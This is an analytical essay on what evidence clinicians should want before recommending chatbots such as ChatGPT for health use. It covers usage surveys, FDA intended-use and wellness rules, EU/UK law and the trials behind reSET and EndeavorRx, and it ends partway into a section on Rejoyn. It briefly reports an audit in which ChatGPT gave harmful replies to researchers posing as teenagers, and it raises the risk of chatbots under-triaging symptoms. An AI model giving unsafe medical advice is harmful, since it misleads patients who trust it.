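# What evidence should a clinician demand before recommending a general-purpose chatbot to patients?

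## Kinds of chatbot and kinds of recommendation

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject. Their makers do not sell them as medical products, and no regulator requires evidence of medical benefit before their public release. Patients still ask them health questions, and doctors, nurses and pharmacists have to decide what to tell those patients.

A doctor needs far less evidence to recommend a chatbot for writing a list of questions than for treating depression, but a patient may not know which use the doctor means. For example, a man of 54 has just started amlodipine for high blood pressure, and he has slept badly and felt low since his divorce. He asks his doctor whether he should use ChatGPT until his next appointment in three months. If the doctor says yes, the man may take it as permission to keep pasting in his blood results, as he already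 does. He may also think the doctor is recommending it for preparing questions for the next visit, asking about a new symptom late at night, or even treating his low mood.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. Other pollsters get somewhat different numbers because they ask different questions. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in a February and March poll that 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year. In May, KFF found that 29% did so at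 least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Overall, roughly a third of US adults use AI for health, and the share is rising, though a clinic's own share will depend on its patients. In the Pew survey, it was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over.

The man is unusual in raising the subject. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and 29% said that no patient had told them about using AI. While 30% believed that most of their patients probably use it, only 8% said that most disclose it.

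### Four products

Patients who mention "AI" usually mean a general-purpose chatbot. Among US consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

Some general assistants now have a health section, where users can connect their medical records and the data from a watch or phone. OpenAI opened one to US adults in July 2026, saying that it supports professional care but does not replace it. Microsoft offers another and states in *About Copilot Health* that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. These sections add personal data and extra privacy terms to the assistant, but they do not make it a medical product. OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the health section. In response,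 it let ordinary chats draw on the connected records, with the user's permission.

Wellness apps help people with healthy habits, such as counting calories, tracking sleep and exercising regularly. One example is MyFitnessPal, which users can link to ChatGPT. Some wellness apps have their own chatbot, which often runs on another company's foundation model (the large trained model underlying the product). A patient may therefore be talking to much the same model as in a general-purpose chatbot, under a different name and with different instructions.

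An authorised digital therapeutic is software that is itself the treatment for a named condition and has permission to be sold as a medical device, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A recent example is Click Therapeutics' Motivista, a prescription smartphone program for adults with the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and social withdrawal, which patients use alongside outpatient care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). It is not a conversational chatbot. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen writes for an app vendor with an interest in the matter, but anyone can check the list.

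A patient can have all four on one phone and may not know which is which. The clinician has to know, because evidence applies to the product researchers studied. A good trial of Motivista, for example, is no reason to recommend ChatGPT.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose developer has adjusted billions of numerical settings until it became good at continuing text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "take this tablet with a glass of", nearly all of the probability falls on "water". After "swollen ankles can be a sign of", it spreads over several continuations. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.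 Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies, and many current models generate pages of working before the reply that the user sees. Some also search the web or read a connected record, but they still generate the reply token by token.

Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, describes general-purpose chatbots as "probabilistic systems built to generate convincing outputs". This is a fair account of the mechanism but weak evidence that the answers are poor, since the most probable continuation of a medical question is very often the correct one. However, wrong answers are written as fluently as right ones, so patients have little to tell them apart by.

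Random word selection is one reason the same question can get different answers, since a different word early in the reply can change everything after it. Answers also depend on how the patient phrases the question, the earlier conversation, any stored memories or connected records, and the model version. In July 2026, free users of ChatGPT got one model for health questions, and paying users could have a stronger one. So a doctor who types a question into a chatbot at the desk and likes the reply has learned only how one version handled one wording on one occasion. Asking several times, in the words a patient would use, gives a better but still rough idea of how the chatbot will answer patients.

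### Four kinds of recommendation

The most limited step a clinician can take is to give guidance on a chatbot the patient already uses. If a man is already pasting in his blood results, his doctor can ask what else he uses the chatbot for, tell him not to stop or change a tablet on its advice, and name the symptoms he should phone about whatever the chatbot's answer. This guidance doesn't endorse the product, and if the doctor declined to discuss it, the man would keep using it without the warnings.

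The next kind of recommendation is for a low-risk task. The doctor might suggest that the patient use ChatGPT to draw up questions for his next visit or to put the amlodipine leaflet into plainer words. The risk is low because the doctor will see the questions and the patient can check the plainer version against the leaflet. There is some sign that patients value this sort of help. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 46% of survey respondents who had used AI for health information said it made them more confident in talking with a provider. However, they had chosen to use it, and nobody measured whether their visits went better.

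Recommending a chatbot for health decisions or ongoing support is a bigger step. Suppose that a month later his ankles swell. Amlodipine often causes this and it is usually harmless, but heart failure causes it too. If he asks the chatbot, it might under-triage him, meaning that its advice is less urgent than his condition requires, and no professional would be there to catch the error. He might also use it for emotional support, talking about the divorce most nights, and its effect on him would build up over weeks in which no clinician sees the conversations. In the Pew survey, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reported, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they do more to help, though the survey measured opinions about other people rather than outcomes.

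Finally, a clinician can recommend a chatbot as treatment, telling the man that using it should relieve his depression, perhaps in place of a talking therapy or a drug. The maker of a digital therapeutic has to support this claim before the FDA lets the product on the market. A doctor who makes the claim for a general assistant does so without the maker's backing.

Physicians already draw distinctions of this sort. The AMA asked how much they want their patients to use AI for particular tasks:

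| Task | Would want it sometimes or definitely | Would want it rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medications and side effects | 68% | 17% |
| General health questions | 64% | 15% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 43% | 37% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 40% | 35% |
| Second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan | 37% | 40% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 31% | 49% |

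The table's order makes sense, but explaining a patient's own results is closer to a health decision than to a low-risk task. Although putting a pathology report into plain English resembles explaining a drug leaflet, the leaflet is the same for everyone who takes the drug. The report is about this patient, and a mistaken explanation could frighten or falsely reassure him days before anyone corrects it. The table records what doctors prefer and doesn't show that the tasks at the top are safe.

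Some patients will also use a chatbot for tasks their clinician did not recommend it for. A patient who opens a general assistant to write a list of questions for an appointment can ask about his ankles in the next message. A clinician who recommends a chatbot for the list should expect some of this, and should tell patients at the time what not to use it for.

### What a clinician's word changes

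Even if a third of adults already use chatbots for health, there are three reasons, apart from the clinician's legal position, to think their encouragement still matters.

A doctor's recommendation most clearly affects trust. In May, eight in ten adults told KFF they were confident they could tell true from false in health information from a doctor, while 56% said so of AI chatbots. A recommendation lends some of that confidence to the chatbot, which could matter most for people who have not used one for health advice. In the earlier KFF poll, 69% of those who used AI for physical health advice trusted it for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who did not. One poll can't show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use, but a recommendation encourages both.

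A clinician's recommendation probably leads patients to use a chatbot more. Someone who looked something up now and then may start consulting it weekly and telling it more. Heavier use increases any benefit, but also the chance of getting a rare bad answer. This is an inference, since no survey cited here measured how much a recommendation increases use.

The chatbot may also replace other care. In the KFF poll, 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. West Health and Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped seeing a provider because of what the AI told them. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, but the survey could not identify which. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14%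 of the insured. For a patient with no access to a therapist, the chatbot does not replace other care, and the doctor may have to choose between recommending it and offering no help at all. A clinician should then compare the chatbot with no help, but the lack of an alternative is not evidence that an untested product works.

### Trials, benchmarks and audits

When the AMA asked physicians what evidence they look for before using an AI tool in their own work, half picked peer-reviewed literature and 40% picked US clinical trials. But published research includes several quite different kinds of evidence.

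In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to get either the product or something else, then compare how the two groups fare. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. This matters a good deal for a condition like low mood. The man in the surgery came in during a bad spell, and he would probably feel somewhat better in three months whatever he did. If he used a chatbot throughout, he might well credit it for the improvement.

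What a trial can show about a chatbot depends on the comparator, the alternative it is tested against. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which Heinz and colleagues compared a generative AI chatbot with a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the chatbot group. This is evidence that the chatbot was better than waiting, but the trial did not test whether it was better than a self-help book, a web search or a therapist. Heinz and colleagues had also built their chatbot for therapy, so the trial is not direct evidence about ChatGPT.

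An effect size expresses how large the difference between the groups was, so it means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group received. A common version divides the difference in average change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Suppose that scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fall by 6 points with a chatbot and by 3 on a waiting list, with a standard deviation of 5. The effect size is (6 − 3) / 5 = 0.6, which researchers conventionally call moderate. If the comparison group had instead received usual care and improved by 5 points, the effect size for the same chatbot and patients would be (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.2, which is small.

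A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or conversations with a scoring method. OpenAI, for instance, works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and rubrics listing what a strong reply should contain. It grades its models' replies on accuracy, safety, communication and whether they send people to care when they should. Benchmarks are quick to repeat, which makes them good for comparing models. No patient takes part, though, so a high score cannot show that anyone understood the reply, acted on it sensibly or got better.

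In a simulated-patient audit, testers look for failures by having people or programs play patients, and reviewers grade the replies. Ruani describes a study of this type in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and sent ChatGPT 1,200 prompts; they judged more than half of the responses harmful. OpenAI has since replaced the models they tested. Auditors choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so even at the time, the figure did not mean that half of teenagers' conversations went wrong. An audit can prove that a failure happens, but finding out how often it happens to ordinary patients requires studying ordinary use.

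## Why general assistants can be sold without medical evidence

The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not have to run any of these studies before releasing a model. In the United States, this is because whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do.

### The definition of a device

Under US law, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure, ease or prevent a disease, or intends it to affect the structure or function of the body (FDA, *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*). Software can meet this definition without any hardware of its own.

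The FDA explains the role of intent with a phone app that switches on a small light. The app is not a medical device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but an app with identical code and the same light would be one, much like an ophthalmoscope, if its maker promoted it to doctors for examining patients.

In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the Act excluded five kinds of software: programs for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, transferring or displaying data, and some kinds of clinical decision support. The FDA can also choose not to enforce the rules against a product that meets the definition, which it calls enforcement discretion. In either case, nobody at the FDA has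 looked at the product's evidence, so the difference matters little to a clinician.

### How the FDA infers intent

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA infers this intent from evidence and need not take the company's word for it. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose for which it is neither labelled nor advertised.

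Some companies wanted the FDA to judge a product's intended use by promotional claims alone. The agency refused when it revised the regulation, and explained why in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021). The statute uses the word "intended" rather than "claimed", as four Supreme Court justices pointed out in their dissent in a 2000 tobacco case. The majority left the question open. The FDA also cited a 1976 House report on the Medical Device Amendments, in which the committee wrote that the government may consider a product's use when deciding whether it is a device.

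The regulation does contain a safeguard for companies. The FDA will not conclude that a firm intends a new use solely because the firm knows that health care providers use its device that way. However, the safeguard applies only to devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and general assistants are neither. So OpenAI's knowledge of what its users do could, in principle, count against it. It can hardly plead ignorance, since hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

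The FDA has seldom relied on this kind of evidence. An older version of the regulation required manufacturers to supply labelling for any unadvertised use they knew of. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule* that drug and biotech industry groups asked the agency to delete this clause and a related one, both rarely enforced. The current regulation drops the labelling requirement but still lists known use as evidence.

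### The general wellness policy

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. A wellness claim can promise help with relaxation, sleep, fitness or weight without mentioning disease. It can mention a chronic disease only to say that a healthy habit may reduce its risk or help someone live well with it, and only where doctors generally accept the link.

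A company could sell the man with high blood pressure and low mood an app that tracks his sleep and exercise, and claim that this may help people live well with anxiety. If it claimed that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, it would be selling a medical device. The app might be the same in both cases, and a trial might show that it does nothing for him. The FDA cautions that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

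The FDA judges risk by asking whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that may be unsafe without specific controls. Its examples of products that fail this test are sunlamps, implants, skin lasers, electrical brain stimulation and a test that draws blood. These hazards are physical, but a chatbot's main hazard is that someone believes a wrong answer, so the FDA's questions do little to separate a safe chatbot from an unsafe one.

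The January 2026 revision mostly concerned watches and other wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the FDA now expressly allows non-invasive products to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar measures under the policy, if the readings are only for wellness. The product may suggest that a professional evaluation could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or quote a clinical threshold.

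Suppose the man's watch shows 158 over 96. The watch can suggest that he see a clinician, but it would fall outside the policy if it told him he had hypertension. If he types the same numbers into ChatGPT, it will probably tell him that they are in the range doctors call hypertension. The restriction on the watch does not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a blood pressure monitor.

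### Decision support for professionals

The exclusion for clinical decision support has four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

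A program that reads a patient's cholesterol results and gives the doctor a list of suitable drugs, with the reasons for them, can meet all four criteria. If it does, it is not a device, and its maker needs no FDA authorisation. The exclusion depends on the doctor being able to catch mistakes. Faruq and Deoras cite automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else, so the FDA does not extend the exclusion to software for urgent decisions.

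Congress's exemption for clinical decision-support software does not cover software that advises patients, who have less training than doctors to check a recommendation. The FDA states that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is a program that calculates an insulin dose for someone with diabetes.

The FDA also revised this guidance in January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it set conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that gives a professional a single recommendation instead of a list still counts as a device, but the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate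 and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one particular antibiotic for the doctor to consider. The same policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January to correct a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

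The FDA issued both revisions without public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size and quote the FDA commissioner, Makary, as saying that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence. However, the revisions did not change the position of patients, because the words "health care professional" are in the statute and the FDA cannot remove them.

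A program sold to patients for working out whether swollen ankles mean heart failure would be a medical device, while a similar one for doctors might not be. ChatGPT will answer the same question for patients, but it is not regulated as a device because OpenAI does not offer it for that purpose.

### How OpenAI describes ChatGPT

Under OpenAI's terms of use, customers should not treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar people from using its services to give tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's health section in January 2026, it said the section could help people understand recent test results and prepare for appointments, but was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Microsoft's disclaimer for Copilot Health is nearly the same.

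*Is my software a medical device?*, by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, cites OpenAI's health section as proof that "claims, not capability, draw the line". On this account, OpenAI's careful wording has kept the product in the wellness category, so it has not needed an FDA submission, though the political climate probably helped too.

"Wellness" describes the health section poorly, because a user who connects his medical records will get answers about named diseases, not just sleep and exercise. The patient education category in the FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* fits better. It covers software that helps patients understand a condition or ask their doctor suitable questions, even when it filters the information to suit the individual. It does not cover software that its maker intends for assessing a particular patient. The same list includes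 programs that only display laboratory results, unless their makers intend them to interpret the results.

Explaining someone's own test results is close to the boundary between patient education and a medical device. OpenAI also built and advertised a dedicated space for medical records, and both design and advertising count as evidence of intent. A disclaimer is evidence against that intent, but the regulation doesn't make it decisive. The FDA could therefore reasonably argue that some functions of the health section are devices, and OpenAI could reasonably answer that they are patient education.

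Consumer chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. When the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to advise on generative AI devices for mental health, its chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools. She limited it to products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

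### The same advice from three products

Consider a sentence of standard advice: "Call an ambulance if you have chest pain that spreads to your arm or jaw."

This sentence would not make an electronic first-aid manual a medical device. The FDA lists encyclopedias of first-aid and emergency care as examples of software that is not a device, because they are reference works. The manual gives every reader the same advice, and the reader has to decide whether it applies.

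Now the man types into ChatGPT that his chest has been tight for twenty minutes and his left arm aches, and the reply contains the same sentence. This time the advice responds to his symptoms, so he is likely to take it as a judgement about him. ChatGPT is still not regulated as a device, because OpenAI offers it for general use. A phone light is in much the same position when a doctor shines it into a patient's eye.

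A third company sells an app that asks about symptoms and tells people where to go for care. The app is intended for a medical purpose, and the decision support exclusion cannot apply because its users are patients, so it probably meets the definition of a device. The maker still may not need authorisation, because the FDA lists types of lower-risk software against which it does not intend to enforce the rules. These include symptom checklists that advise when to see a professional and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. If the app instead used signals from a watch to detect a heart attack, the FDA would expect to review it before sale.

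A product sold for triage may have no more FDA-reviewed evidence behind it than ChatGPT does, so a clinician should check whether it has FDA authorisation and what that authorisation covers.

### Intended purpose in the EU and UK

European law has a similar concept, intended purpose, which gives even more weight to the maker's words. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines it by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional and sales material and in its clinical evaluation, and does not include how people are known to use the product. The recitals add that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a health care setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

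The EU's highest court had already taken this approach under the previous law. In *Brain Products* (2012), a company objected that a rival was selling equipment for recording brain activity without certifying it as a medical device. The court held that equipment which records bodily functions is not a medical device unless its manufacturer intends it for medical use. A European regulator would therefore find it harder than the FDA would to classify ChatGPT as a medical device based on how people use it.

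The EU is stricter than the US once a maker claims a medical purpose. It has no equivalent of the broad US exclusion for software that supports professionals' decisions. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs certification from an independent body, and the chest pain app would be hard to sell without it.

Great Britain still uses its own 2002 regulations, which also define intended purpose by the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The UK regulator, the MHRA, applied this rule to large language models in a 2023 blog post. It said that a model built for general purposes, with no medical claims, is unlikely to be a medical device, while one that the developer has adapted or directed towards medical purposes probably is. That test is harder to apply to a health section that explains a user's own records than to a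 plain chatbot. When OpenAI announced its health section, it left the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of the first release. Device law may have been one reason, but data protection law could equally explain the exclusion.

### Should actual use count?

Some patient advocates and researchers want regulators to look past the maker's stated purpose. At the November 2025 hearing, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She said many teenagers and young adults use them for mental health support without any evidence that they are safe or effective. Her colleague Luis Gil Abinader told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, called the line between wellness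 tools and mental health devices flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

The current rules also give makers of general assistants a reason not to seek the evidence that clinicians would most like to have. A company that tests its assistant as a treatment for depression and advertises the result must go through FDA review. It avoids the review by making no such claim, even when it knows that depressed people rely on the assistant.

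One argument against regulating general assistants is that they resemble books and search engines, which people have long consulted about symptoms. The comparison holds when someone asks what amlodipine does. It is weaker when someone describes his own symptoms and asks what to do, because a book cannot take his details into account and a search engine mostly leaves him to choose among sources. An assistant may well do better than either, which is a reason to measure how people fare with it rather than rely on the resemblance.

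Defenders also point to access. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which sells the emotional support app Ash, told the committee that unmet need is driving people towards generative AI and that well-designed products offer real benefits at low risk. He has a commercial interest, but the need is real. If a general assistant had to pass a full device review, its maker might block health questions, and the people with the fewest alternatives would lose most.

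Several commenters on the FDA's 2021 intended use rule had already raised the free speech objection, arguing that the rule violated the First Amendment. The FDA kept the rule largely as proposed. That dispute was about how companies promote drugs and devices. The question is harder for chatbots because the product is text, so a rule about what an assistant may tell someone with chest pain comes close to a rule about publishing medical information.

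The practical difficulties seem to me the more serious obstacle, and even supporters of regulation acknowledge them.

Zuckerman told the committee that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially with the FDA's resources. A maker's knowledge that people use its product medically is also a loose standard for regulation. People weigh medicines on kitchen scales and look down children's throats with phone lights, and the makers surely know it. A regulator that relied on actual use would have to decide how much medical use turns a general product into a medical one, and which of a chatbot's thousands of medical uses the maker has to test.

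Regulating particular functions would avoid much of this. When a product combines device functions with others, the FDA's existing policy is to review only the device functions. The agency could leave ordinary conversation alone and ask for evidence on a feature that a company has built and advertised for interpreting a patient's own laboratory results. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study how language models respond to people in distress, made similarly limited requests at the hearing. They asked the FDA to act against chatbots that falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and to support better evaluation of general-purpose models that people use for mental health.

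## What authorised therapy software had to prove

How much evidence a company needs before it can sell software as a treatment depends on the risk the FDA assigns to that type of device and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

### Device classes and the three routes

The FDA puts every type of device into one of three classes. Devices in every class must meet general controls, such as truthful labelling, good manufacturing practice and the reporting of harm. Class I carries the least risk, and most of its devices, such as elastic bandages, can be sold without review. Class II devices also need special controls, which are extra conditions the FDA writes for a particular type of device. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, Class III covers devices that support or sustain life, or are important in preventing impairment of health.

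The most common way to get permission is 510(k) clearance. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. For many kinds of device, a company can show this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial.

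A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the company has to show that general controls, plus special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type of device and writes the special controls for it. Other companies can then use the product as a predicate, so one De Novo decision can affect what many later products have to prove.

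Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for class III devices. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the company must demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of the device itself, independently of any other product.

The FDA says it approves only devices that go through premarket approval. It clears devices under 510(k) and grants De Novo requests. Its rules forbid companies from implying that 510(k) clearance is official approval. An advertisement that calls a therapy app "FDA approved" is therefore usually wrong.

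The FDA puts prescription software that delivers a behavioural therapy for a psychiatric condition, alongside a clinician's outpatient care, in class II, and calls it a computerised behavioural therapy device. Under the special controls, the company must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate the model as the software delivers it. The company must also document the software and test it for faults. The labels for patients and doctors must show how to use the program, list the compatible phones, and warn that the program is not a stand-alone therapy or a substitute for medication. The label for doctors must also summarise the clinical testing.

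These controls do not set a minimum benefit or mention randomised trials, comparators or follow-up after treatment ends. In practice, the FDA looks for a randomised trial with a reasonable control arm, good blinding, suitable outcome measures and enough time to show a clinical benefit, according to *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a presentation by an official who reviews psychiatric devices. Reviewers decide in each case what is reasonable or suitable, so their decisions show the working standard more clearly than the regulation does.

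### reSET for substance use

The FDA wrote these controls in 2017, when it granted the De Novo request for reSET, a prescription app from Pear Therapeutics. The app has 61 lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy. In one lesson, patients identify the situations that lead them to use drugs. After most lessons, they answer questions until they have got each one right three times. Clinicians can follow their patients' progress and reported cravings on a dashboard.

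The FDA's decision, available in full from Innolitics, rests on a trial of 507 adults who had recently started outpatient treatment. Half received usual treatment for 12 weeks, with four to six hours of therapy a week. The other half had two hours less therapy each week and used a desktop version of the program. The researchers measured abstinence in weeks 9 to 12 from urine tests and patients' own reports, counting missing results as failures.

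| Patients | Abstinent with usual treatment | Abstinent with the program and less therapy |
|---|---|---|
| All 507 | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| The 399 whose main drug was not an opioid | 17.6% | 40.3% |
| The 108 whose main drug was an opioid | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| The 275 already abstinent at the start | 40.9% | 54.1% |
| The 232 not abstinent at the start | 3.0% | 10.1% |

The most impressive result, 40% against 18%, excludes the people for whom the program did not work. Among everyone in the trial, the difference was about 14 percentage points, or one more abstinent patient for every seven who used the program. That is still a worthwhile gain in a condition that is hard to treat, particularly as patients using the program saw their therapists less. They were also less likely to drop out of treatment (28% against 37%).

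The same result can look larger as an odds ratio. Odds are the share of patients who succeed divided by the share who do not, so they were 0.297 / 0.703 = 0.42 with the program and 0.160 / 0.840 = 0.19 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 2.2, although the proportion of abstinent patients was only 1.9 times as high with the program. The result also depends on the analysis. When Campbell and colleagues published the trial, they reported an odds ratio of 1.62, according to *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men*, a paper on a later online program.

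People whose main drug was an opioid did worse with the program than without it, so the FDA excluded them from the indication, the statement of whom a product is for and what it is meant to do. In December 2018 the FDA cleared a related product, reSET-O, for people with opioid use disorder who were taking buprenorphine. Pear could claim that reSET-O helped keep these patients in treatment, but not that it increased abstinence. A clinician who knew only that the FDA had authorised Pear's software for addiction could easily have expected the wrong thing from it.

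The trial's main weakness is that patients using the program could win prizes for completing lessons and for negative drug tests, while patients in the other group could not win any. Most prizes were worth about $1, and a few were worth $80 to $100. Rewarding people for abstinence is itself a treatment, known as contingency management, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the lessons. The FDA dealt with this by authorising reSET only as an addition to a reward system. However, if a clinic chose no rewards, the app gave virtual ones, and nobody had tested the program in that form.

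The trial was also unblinded, so patients and staff knew who had the program. Most patients used it mainly at the clinic, where they had extra contact with staff. The FDA considered a separate analysis of patients who used it elsewhere, and those patients still did better than the comparison group. The agency accepted a side-by-side comparison of the content as support for the change from a desktop program to a phone app.

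The FDA did not evaluate any benefit beyond 12 weeks, though the researchers had tested patients' urine again at three and six months. Pear had to state this limit, which matters because people with this condition often relapse after treatment ends.

### EndeavorRx for childhood ADHD

In 2020 the FDA granted a De Novo request for EndeavorRx, a video game from Akili Interactive for children aged 8 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The child steers a character by tilting a tablet and taps targets as they appear, for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week. The game gets harder or easier depending on how well the child is doing.

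*A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (Kollins, DeLoss, Cañadas and colleagues, 2020) compared Akili's game with another game in 348 children over four weeks. Akili paid for the trial. The control game had similar rewards but lacked the part Akili believed was the treatment. This sham control served the same purpose as a placebo pill. Parents, children and investigators did not know who had which game, so hope and novelty should have affected both groups about equally. In this respect the trial was better than the one behind reSET.

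The main outcome was a score on the Test of Variables of Attention, a computer test of how quickly and consistently a child responds. The EndeavorRx group improved by 0.93 points on average and the control group by 0.03. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3.15, so the effect size was (0.93 − 0.03) / 3.15 = 0.29, which is small. The difference was statistically significant, meaning one this large would be unlikely if the two games worked equally well.

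Parents and clinicians also rated the children's symptoms and daily functioning. According to the FDA's decision, the groups' ratings did not differ in a statistically meaningful way, although some averages favoured EndeavorRx.

The attention test was therefore a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for what patients and families care about. A surrogate is useful if improving it reliably improves those things too. Colder Carras, a researcher with no connection to Akili, told PsychiatryOnline that better scores were "well and good" but asked whether the game would change how children function with family or friends.

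Akili had some evidence that it might. In a second study, 206 children played the game for a month, and parents' and clinicians' ratings of them improved significantly. The children whose attention scores rose most also improved in reading and maths. But the study had no group that went without the game, so the ratings may have improved with time alone, or because parents who had watched a month of daily practice expected progress. A pilot study of 19 children with autism and ADHD suggests this expectation can be strong, since half the parents in the control group thought the control game had improved their child's attention.

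The second study does not confirm that the game improves daily life, because the randomised trial tested the same question with a proper comparison and did not find the benefit. Clinicians will often see the same pattern with chatbots, where users report feeling better but trials with a fair control group find no difference.

Catalá-López and Hutton (2020), in *Digital health interventions for children with ADHD*, praised the trial's size and blinding but pointed to other gaps. Four weeks is short for a condition that can last for years. The main analysis left out some children after randomisation because of missing data or invalid tests. The trial also excluded children with other significant psychiatric diagnoses and those on ADHD medication, who make up many of the patients at an ordinary clinic. Of the 857 children screened, 482 did not meet the entry criteria, mainly because their attention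 test scores were not low enough.

The FDA worded the indication to reflect the evidence. EndeavorRx is for improving attention "as measured by computer-based testing", and children who use it "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms, such as hyperactivity". The wording is accurate, but a parent could easily miss the significance of the phrase about testing. In December 2023 the FDA extended the age range to 17 and kept the same computer-based measure.

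### Rejoyn for depression

Rejoyn, from the drug company Otsuka, is closer to what the man with low mood might want. It is a six-week phone program for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. Patients do 18 memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and read 18 short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

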